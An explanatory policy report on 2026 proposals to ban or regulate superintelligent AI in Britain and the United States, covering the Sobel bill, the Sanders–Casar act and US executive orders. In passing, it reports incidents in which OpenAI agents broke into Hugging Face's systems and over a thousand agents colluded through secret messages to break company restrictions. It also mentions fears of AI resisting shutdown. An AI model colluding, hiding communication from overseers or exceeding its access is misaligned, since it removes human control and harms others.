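Andy Burnham gave the best indication of its likely contents on 30 November, when he answered Byrne with four principles for AI. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good ends, which for Burnham includes keeping powerful models away from "bad actors".

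Byrne welcomed the principles as an echo of his committee's report, and the two do overlap on incident reporting and verification. Experts stationed inside the companies would see more than occasional inspectors would, but they might grow too close to the people they were checking. The principle about bad actors is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of the most capable models, though Burnham may not have meant it that way. The principles do not specify who would set the limits on risk or whether officials could stop a release. Burnham described them as the start of "a conversation about global guardrails", to continue through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, so they may become a diplomatic text before a British bill.

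The companies may resist less than ministers once feared. Burnham said he had spoken to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and had heard from some in the industry that "intervention is needed". This is his account of private conversations, and a company that wants intervention in general could still oppose a power to halt its own releases.

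## The British bill to ban superintelligence

The Commons committee wants a regulator that could deal with dangerous AI case by case, whereas Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the kill-switch amendment, wants Parliament to criminalise superintelligence. On 8 September 2026 he introduced a private member's bill to prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating it in the United Kingdom. The bill would also restrict work that its drafters regard as steps towards superintelligence. Frontier laboratories already do some of this work, so these restrictions would affect them much sooner than the ban itself.

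### Where the bill came from

ControlAI drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, leads the group's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 parliamentarians supported it.

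Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The Commons then decides whether the MP may introduce the bill. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026) lists the decision on Sobel's bill. MPs often let such bills through without a vote, so the result is weak evidence of how many of them want a ban.

UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) calls the bill the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while ControlAI's draft is titled the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The provisions described below are from a May 2026 version of ControlAI's draft, and Parliament's official text may differ. The wording seems to have changed at least slightly over the summer. In September the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a definition of superintelligence that refers to a system's "capability", where the May draft has "capabilities".

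### A definition based on power over the state

Section 3 of the draft defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so a system that has always behaved well could still qualify. This follows from the supporters' view that it would be too late to act once a superintelligent system had shown hostile intent. The definition doesn't mention human intelligence, whereas the American bill would also cover AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office.

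Sobel's kill-switch amendment defined superintelligence as AI that could act "autonomously" and escape human oversight. The draft bill drops both conditions. A model that obeyed its operator perfectly could therefore count as superintelligent if a hostile government could use it to defeat British defences.

The word "circumvent" also sets a lower bar than "neutralise". In 2024 a ransomware gang disrupted blood testing at several London hospitals, and the police could not prevent it. An AI system that could run many such attacks at once might meet the definition, although few people would call it superintelligent. A court would have to decide how much damage to national security is "serious".

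### Resources, skills and accelerants

Nobody can directly measure how close a project is to superintelligence, so the draft also regulates three kinds of precursor. The home secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, would specify them in secondary legislation, and the draft requires some to be included from the start.

| Precursor | What the home secretary must include | Main legal effect |
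|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing capacity from chips designed mainly for AI | Large suppliers keep records of their customers |
| Skill | Cyber attack, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons | Developers take precautions against improving the skill, and improving it on purpose is a crime |
| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Pursuing it is a crime |

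A skill counts only if the AI system can exercise it "independently". A person can supply the computers or carry out the system's instructions, but the skill doesn't count if a person has to direct the important steps. An agent that can break into a network after someone gives it a target would meet this test, while a program that helps a security expert write one piece of attack code probably would not.

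Automated research means aiming to have AI do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI system has material autonomy if it influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

The home secretary "must" make these lists, but the draft sets no deadline. A government that disliked the law could delay the lists and so keep the precursor rules from taking effect for months or years, although campaigners could ask a court to make it act. The ban on superintelligence itself doesn't depend on the lists and would begin three months after the bill became law.

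### Intentional and reckless development

Section 7 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or facilitate its development, and a second offence to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Section 9 makes it a separate offence to deploy or operate such a system.

The intentional offence is broad because the bill automatically treats any work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, or any work on an accelerant, as facilitating superintelligence. A prosecutor would not have to prove that a company wanted to build superintelligence or had come close to doing so.

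Good intentions would not be a defence. Nor would following a voluntary code or a company's own safety policy, unless a law required it. A developer could be guilty even if it kept every promise it made in Seoul. Sobel and ControlAI evidently do not want companies to use safety policies to justify going ahead. However, the draft lets a judge consider efforts to reduce risk when sentencing.

Recklessness depends more on how the developer behaved. The prosecution must show there was a substantial risk, and that the developer either failed to consider it properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. If the work has materially improved a precursor skill, the court presumes the risk was substantial.

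The home secretary would also prescribe precautions for developers under section 13. Developers would have to filter dangerous material out of training data, avoid rewarding a model for dangerous skills, and manage harmless abilities that could carry over into dangerous ones. Before making these rules, the home secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces a particular risk, and would have to review that explanation at least every six months. The burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk. Breaking the rules would be an offence. If the breach was connected with the risk, it would also be enough to prove recklessness unless the developer produced evidence to the contrary.

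### Monitoring, inspections and emergency directions

The home secretary could require the largest suppliers of AI computing to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one uses and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. Suppliers of any size would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. Banks have similar duties on money laundering, but they can at least see where a payment goes, whereas a cloud company often can't tell whether a customer's chips are training a weather model or an automated hacking system.

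Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test any AI system there. They could also bar the company from watching the tests or keeping details of them, so that it could not train its next model to pass. This would give the state a right of access to models on British premises, which the AI Security Institute lacks. The draft calls these visits "challenge inspections", a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which one country can ask for a short-notice inspection of another.

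A *suspension notice* could order a company to stop an activity. To issue one, the home secretary would need reasonable grounds to believe both that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The draft doesn't limit how long a notice can last and provides no special route of appeal, so a company would probably have to challenge it through judicial review, the court procedure for disputing government decisions.

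The home secretary could issue an *emergency direction*, even without a breach, when a precursor skill reached or approached a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction could last up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons. Unlike Sobel's kill switch, which was for an emergency already under way, this power would let a minister stop a training run because of a worrying test result. It is probably the most useful part of the draft, and it would work without the rest of the bill.

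### Penalties and reach

An individual could go to prison for life for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion. If the offence continued, a court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, which for the same company would be about £2.7 million a day. The court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, data and hardware and normally order their destruction.

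The same maximum penalties apply to work on an accelerant, so a researcher who helped to automate AI research could in theory get the same sentence as someone who built a system able to defeat the army. A judge could pass a much lighter sentence, but the possibility of life imprisonment would influence where researchers chose to work.

Junior staff could be liable too, because anyone who takes part in an offence counts as having committed it. To escape liability, employees would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. To soften this, the draft protects whistleblowers and creates a reporting scheme for people who accidentally break the rules after taking the prescribed measures.

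The bill does not make work done wholly abroad an offence. But work counts as done in the UK if a substantial part of its technical, computing, operational or organisational steps takes place there. Google DeepMind could not avoid the ban just by renting computers in Texas while its London staff designed and managed the training. It would also have to move much of that work abroad.

### A London laboratory in 2026

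Suppose Parliament has passed the May draft, the home secretary has made the necessary regulations, and a London laboratory trains a general-purpose model. The laboratory's previous model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, and the new one succeeds in six out of ten. The laboratory also has AI agents that choose, run and interpret experiments on its next model, while researchers read a weekly summary.

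The new model isn't superintelligent under section 3, since breaking into a small simulated network is a long way from defeating the state. But it has a precursor skill under section 5 because it chooses and carries out the attack by itself. Section 13 defines a material improvement as one that experts would regard as meaningful, and they would almost certainly regard a rise from one success to six that way. Sections 7 and 8 also refer to a material improvement without defining it, but a court would probably apply the same meaning.

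The laboratory's liability for the hacking skill then depends on how the skill improved. If the laboratory trained the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities, it committed the intentional offence under section 7. This is true even if it meant to sell the model to hospitals to test their security, because a beneficial purpose is no defence.

If the laboratory only wanted the model to write better software and the hacking ability was a by-product, the intentional offence would be hard to prove. Under section 8, the court would still presume a substantial risk. The laboratory's best defence would be that it had followed the prescribed precautions and taken the risk seriously. But those precautions must also cover abilities, such as programming, that carry over into precursor skills. Strict regulations could therefore limit how good a British model became at programming, one of the main things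 customers pay for.

Automated research is an offence under section 14 and counts as facilitating superintelligence under section 7. The agents choose their own experiments and nobody approves them in advance, so the laboratory would probably be guilty. It could fairly easily avoid committing an offence by having a researcher approve the plan before each important stage. An engineer who asks an AI system to write code for a design she has already chosen would not be committing an offence either.

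Human approval of automated research could become a formality. Under section 5, a person's involvement doesn't count if it is "nominal or perfunctory", but section 6 has no such condition for automated research. A laboratory might therefore comply with the law even if a researcher approved requests with little or no review.

The bill would criminalize some ordinary frontier work in 2026, including deliberately improving a model's ability to hack autonomously and letting agents run AI research without human approval at each stage. Training a better general-purpose model might be lawful, but that would depend heavily on the regulations. Companies already use AI to build their next models, but outsiders don't know how often a person approves each stage.

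The draft bill makes no exception for defensive or safety research and gives no authority the power to license it. Its prohibitions also bind the Crown, meaning the state, so as written the law would stop GCHQ from developing an AI system that hacks foreign networks on its own. It could also create legal difficulties for the AI Security Institute, whose testers sometimes need to get a model to perform at its best to find out how dangerous it is. Some supporters may want these results, but ministers would surely ask for exemptions.

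### The supporters' case

Sobel told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", not a tool, and that it could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him calling it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". He argued that a country could not be sovereign if it let such a system develop on its territory.

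Supporters argue that if nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains no weapon and is in as much danger as everybody else. This is their answer to the claim that Britain must race to build it before its rivals. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that superintelligence would endanger "the country that built it, as much as the rest of the world". He also cited Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's former chief scientist, who has said the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet.

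A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. The world has come close to nuclear war more than once, even though people have always commanded the weapons. The commentary argues that we can't count on the same luck with a technology that people do not command.

This concern extends beyond Labour. In the January debate on a moratorium, Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, told the Lords that "control is the key issue" and that policies that failed to keep control could end in disaster (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

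Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support it and to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Labour's John McDonnell signed, as did the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The signatories asked for a "coalition of the willing" against a national and international security threat.

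The signatories represent a wide range of parties and experience, but they make up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. Fewer people signed the letter than backed ControlAI's broader campaign. Some of the campaign's supporters may not have had time to sign, while others may see superintelligence as a security threat but not want this particular law.

The case for the ban depends on the claim that a superintelligent system would be uncontrollable. Sobel is confident that this would be true of any such system built with methods like today's. The concern is well founded because no known method guarantees control, but researchers may still find one. A ban that Parliament could lift if they succeeded would fit the evidence better than a permanent one. The draft has no test for lifting the ban, though a later Parliament could always repeal it.

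### Why the government refused

The government said the bill was not the right approach, and ministers have given little detailed criticism of its text. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. The clause on AI agents followed in October.

Ministers gave broader reasons elsewhere. They said that the term "superintelligence" is disputed, that Britain is safer as a leader in AI, and that the country lacks the means to build superintelligence anyway.

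If Britain does lack the means, it would lose little by banning superintelligence alone. But Sobel's bill would also restrict work that Google DeepMind and others might do in London now, and losing that work could weaken Britain's position in AI.

### Vagueness and overreach

A criminal law should let people know in advance what they may not do, particularly when they could go to prison for life. A developer can't easily know whether its model could defeat the police or the intelligence services, because the details of their defences are secret. Supporters can reply that compliance with the precursor rules is easier to measure, because the home secretary could specify particular tests and scores, such as success on a simulated network.

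That reasonably answers the charge of vagueness, but it strengthens the charge of overreach. A rule against any meaningful improvement in a skill is clear, but it covers models that are nowhere near superintelligent, including a weak model that gets slightly better at hacking. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to the American bill, that it would ban traits AI systems already have. The objection has less force against the British definition of superintelligence, but considerable force against the precursor offences.

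The offence of deliberately improving a skill has no minimum level of danger. Supporters might say that this is intentional, because if a system becomes dangerous through many small improvements, a law that covers only the last one would apply too late. Proportionate regulations and sensible prosecutors could also spare low-risk work. But the proportionality requirement applies to the precautions, not to this offence, so anyone considering a career in a British laboratory would have to trust prosecutors' discretion.

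The simplest fix would be to use the threshold from the emergency direction. Improving a skill would then be a crime only if the model had reached, or was approaching, a level that threatened national security. Regulators would still have to choose the level, but a small company could train a modest security tool without risking prosecution.

Other critics doubt the danger itself. UnHerd (2026) reported Sobel's claim that the heads of AI companies put the chance of superintelligence ending all human life at between 10% and 25%. Its commentator thought extinction unlikely because humanity had survived plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. This is weak evidence about AI, which, unlike a natural disaster, could adapt to people's responses. The percentages are not strong evidence either, because they are personal judgements and nobody has a reliable way to calculate them. A much smaller risk of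 extinction would still justify some law, though not necessarily one this broad.

Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, made a more general objection in January, telling the Lords that inquiry and discovery are "deeply ingrained in the human psyche", according to Parallel Parliament. That is a good reason to keep limits on research narrow, but it doesn't rule them out. Britain has limited research on human embryos for decades without ending research in biology.

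### Would the work move abroad?

If Parliament passed the bill, a frontier laboratory could move its researchers to California and continue its work there. The model might be just as dangerous, and British officials would have less influence over it. Driving Google DeepMind's work out of London would also weaken the bill's inspection powers.

British customers could still use ordinary models trained abroad, even those with strong precursor skills, because the offences cover development in Britain and the deployment of superintelligence itself. For example, a British bank could buy an American model that it would be a crime to train in London. This would protect British access to new technology but leave the country even more dependent on foreign developers.

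Supporters can fairly argue that somebody has to go first, and that a government asking others to stop will be more persuasive if it has stopped too. Moving hundreds of researchers and their families is slow and expensive, so not every project would leave. However, the largest companies already have offices in several countries, and the threat of life sentences would probably make them move the affected teams quickly.

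### What Britain could achieve alone

A British ban would not stop an American or Chinese company from building superintelligence, and a system that escaped control elsewhere could still harm Britain. Sobel concedes in the PoliticsHome article that his bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement". He expects it to make the government face the threat, and the draft bill would require ministers to seek a treaty.

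ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. British laws have sometimes served as models abroad. The Climate Change Act 2008 made Britain the first country to set long-term, legally binding targets for cutting emissions, and several others later passed comparable laws. But while a country that cuts its emissions reduces the global total a little whatever others do, a British ban may not reduce the total amount of dangerous AI research if laboratories move from London to San Francisco.

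This trade-off depends heavily on timing. The draft would take effect three months after royal assent, whatever other countries did. Parliament could instead bring in the ban on superintelligence, the computing records, the inspections and the emergency directions immediately, and delay the precursor offences until the United States and China had accepted similar rules. Britain would then have emergency powers and something to offer in negotiations, without first driving its researchers abroad. Agreement could come too late, as supporters might object, but a British law that only moved the research abroad would not prevent that either.

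### The second reading and the bill's prospects

The bill was due for its *second reading*, the first debate on its general principles, on Friday 13 November. Parliament listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills that day. The Commons sits for only five hours on these Fridays, and MPs rarely get through more than a few contested bills.

A bill that MPs have not debated can still pass its second reading at the end of the sitting, unless even one MP shouts "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows objections stopping one bill after another. A bill against lawsuits that silence public debate had its second reading put off for five months. The government opposed Sobel's bill and eleven others were ahead of it, so it almost certainly had neither a debate nor a second reading on 13 November.

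The sponsor of a bill delayed in this way can name another Friday for it. But the bill faces the same problem on later Fridays, and it will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the parliamentary session. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often introduce bills without government backing to raise awareness of an issue. This bill has done fairly well by that standard, since it led to a cross-party letter and made the government state its position.

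Burnham has since moved closer to Sobel's view of the danger. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that on 30 November he warned MPs of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Section 14 would criminalise something close to this. Burnham called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), but did not propose a British offence.

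The bill is therefore very unlikely to become law in its present form. The emergency directions and the computing records have a better chance, because ministers could add them to a government bill without defining superintelligence.

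## The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence in the United States

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's permission to release advanced models. The Act would bind most of the world's frontier developers, while Sobel's similar bill would bind a few laboratories in Britain.

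### Two definitions

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar give two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one. The first covers a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

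The words about modification would stop a company from relying on weak safeguards. A developer might train a very capable model to refuse most requests and then argue that the version on sale isn't superintelligent. The model would still count as superintelligent if a customer could easily remove the refusals. This would matter most for open-weight models.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that matched people at everything without surpassing them at anything would meet the earlier wording but not the later one. Neither wording makes clear which people to compare a model with. A model might do better than the average adult at translation, programming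 and tax law but worse than a specialist in each, and a court would have to decide which comparison Congress meant.

### Precursor traits

The bill would also ban many systems that meet neither definition. According to Reason, the bill lists six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

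The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including for a company's internal use. Covering internal use makes sense, because the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems were in training and evaluation, not on sale. The ban on possession is harsher, because a student who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits could break the law just by keeping it.

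The British draft would cover a system only if it could defeat the country's armed forces, police and other authorities, even if it outperformed people at everything, whereas under the American bill outperforming people would be enough. The British draft also leaves ministers to specify the precursors, and mostly punishes developers for improving a dangerous skill. The American bill lists the traits itself and bans the systems that have them, whoever built them. Developers would therefore know sooner which abilities matter, but the bill would affect far more people.

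### How the pause would turn into a licensing system

| Kind of system | During the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Banned | Banned |
| System with a precursor trait | Banned | Banned |
| Other advanced AI | Development paused | Allowed with the department's permission |
| Less advanced AI | Allowed | Allowed |

The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan. It would cover a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion word-pieces, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of thumb. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the threshold is low for 2026. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A program that only reads medical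 scans would normally fall well below the threshold, but a general-purpose model that helps design drugs might not.

The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take a long time. Few departments are ever literally fully staffed, and this one would have to recruit scarce experts. The Department of Homeland Security took in most of its agencies within about four months of the 2002 law that created it, but those agencies already had staff. Federal agencies also often need a year or more to write a major rule.

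Under the British draft, a reluctant home secretary could weaken the law by not listing the precursors. If a reluctant American president left the department unstaffed, however, the pause would last longer. AI companies would therefore have a strong interest in getting their regulator running quickly, but also a reason to press it for lenient rules.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. This full licensing system goes further than the power to halt releases that the Commons committee wants in Britain. The department, with advice from a board of AI experts, would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle.

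It's reasonable to combine a prohibition with licensing. An official has no good basis for approving superintelligence if nobody knows how to control it, but can judge less dangerous systems one at a time. However, the precursor ban might leave the department with very little to license. If almost every frontier model has one of the six traits, developers would have to remove that trait before they could get approval. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but researchers have no dependable way to make a model lose a skill completely without damaging related ones. A model that can't find security flaws, for example, would probably be worse at fixing them.

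An individual who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, but a company whose last model was good at hacking would struggle to claim that it didn't expect the next one to be good at it too.

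### Would the bill ban models already in use?

Reason argues that the bill would ban AI models that already exist, and the AI Security Institute's test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, support this. Mythos Preview completed a long attack on a simulated company network in most of its attempts, so it can hack into computers. Having just one of the traits listed in the bill is enough for a model to be banned, so Mythos Preview would almost certainly be illegal.

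Other traits might cover far weaker models. Almost any chatbot can bluff in a card game, so a ban on models that can deceive people could apply to most of the industry unless courts read it narrowly.

The evidence on AI research is harder to judge. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Those estimates imply that AI raised the pace of improvement by more than half, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as "greatly". That dispute might not matter, because the trait also covers systems that can automate research, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

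Mythos Preview does not meet the second definition of superintelligence, since breaking into a small undefended network falls far short of overthrowing a government. Whether it meets the first definition is less clear. It probably matches an average adult on a broad range of intellectual tasks, but it does not beat leading experts in most fields.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could quote such marketing as evidence against the company. If Brockman is right, GPT-6 Astra meets the "match or exceed" wording, though not necessarily the narrower one.

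The critics are therefore right about the precursor ban and may be right about the first definition. Judging from their statements, the sponsors would reply that existing systems are part of the problem. They cite what today's models can do as a reason for the law, and Casar wants Congress to immediately ban "AI systems too powerful to control". A developer could also bring a model back into use by removing the dangerous ability. The sponsors' position is consistent, but it makes the bill's title misleading, because someone who supports a ban on superintelligence may not expect to lose the AI system they use at work.

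### Why the sponsors want to act now

The release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, relies heavily on the summer's incidents. According to the release, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. If a leading developer can miss that for so long, it may not notice similar behavior by a more capable system in time to stop it. This is a good argument for legislating before superintelligence exists, but it supports monitoring and containment rules more directly than a ban on possessing existing models.

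The sponsors also want to hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate their technology safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. In their release, the sponsors complain that none of the three has taken "meaningful steps" to honour these promises. That is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which has kept at least one model, Mythos 5.1, from general release, though limiting who can use a model is not the same as pausing development. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry", which is true at least of medicines and passenger aircraft.

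The release's warning about biological weapons is weaker. It says people have used AI to create new viruses, but the viruses in the best-known experiment, from 2025, infected bacteria, not people.

### Supporters and opponents

Some people who build AI support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports both statements. Both employees took a professional risk by speaking publicly, but neither speaks for their company. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have called for more government oversight, which is much weaker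 than a ban.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues instead that companies should distribute superintelligence widely, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Wide distribution would prevent one company or government from monopolising it. But the bill's sponsors fear that nobody could control the technology, and wide distribution would not solve that problem.

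The bill also failed to win over some people who share that fear. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The Stop Rogue AI Act, a milder bill announced on the same day as the ban, relies on voluntary guidelines, according to Common Dreams.

President Trump opposes banning superintelligence and wants the United States to stay ahead of China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that his administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. On 29 September, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though Dickey notes in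 *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. If Congress passed the bill, officials might therefore use "superintelligence" for software that is still legal.

The bill does not adequately address the concern about China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cyber ability, so a year-long pause could let Chinese developers catch up or overtake. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but the pause would begin before these measures had worked. The British campaigners reply that nobody gains by winning a race to something uncontrollable. That argument is persuasive for superintelligence itself,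 but less so for the ordinary advanced models that the pause would also stop.

### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In November 2026, Casar began arguing for a narrower ban on *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He posted "Ban RSI" on X early that month. In an interview released on 11 November, he described a "skinny bill" against RSI as a priority for the next Congress and said it might even attract Republicans.

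A ban on recursive self-improvement would avoid the argument over how to define superintelligence, and it would target the process that many researchers expect to produce it. People could still use today's models for most other work. But Casar has not yet settled what the ban would forbid. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the original bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

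The definition will be difficult because companies already use AI throughout their research. A ban on engineers using AI to write code would greatly slow ordinary work, but companies could easily evade a ban limited to research without human involvement by having someone approve the work as a formality. A workable rule would have to fall between the two, perhaps by requiring a person to understand and approve each important stage, as the British draft tries to do. Even that could considerably slow a company like Anthropic, if METR is right about how much of the company's recent acceleration comes from AI.

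### The bill in December 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had not become law by 5 December. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it, and the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may make the next Congress more receptive. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

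In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). Casar's narrower ban is more likely to win Republican votes, but it has no text yet.

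## The United States: voluntary testing backed by export controls

Sanders and Casar want a federal department to license advanced AI. President Trump's administration rejects licensing, but in June 2026 it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw two new models. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. The administration had no AI law to rely on in either case.

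### From a reporting duty to voluntary tests

Federal oversight of frontier AI began in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

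Developers could still volunteer their models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements with it since 2024, and other developers joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. CAISI cannot block a release either.

The administration reconsidered after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its unusual skill at hacking. A draft order in May would have given officials up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it with anyone else. Trump pulled the draft amid concerns that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.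 The signed order set the period at 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

### The June executive order

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

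Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer can also choose those partners with officials. This is meant to give organisations that run critical infrastructure a head start in finding and fixing their weaknesses.

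The order's 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, though lawyers and journalists often describe them as running up to public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The order's threshold also concerns only cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

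The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models, but this disclaimer covers only that section. A later clause expressly preserves the powers officials already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the order.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group working on cyber defence.

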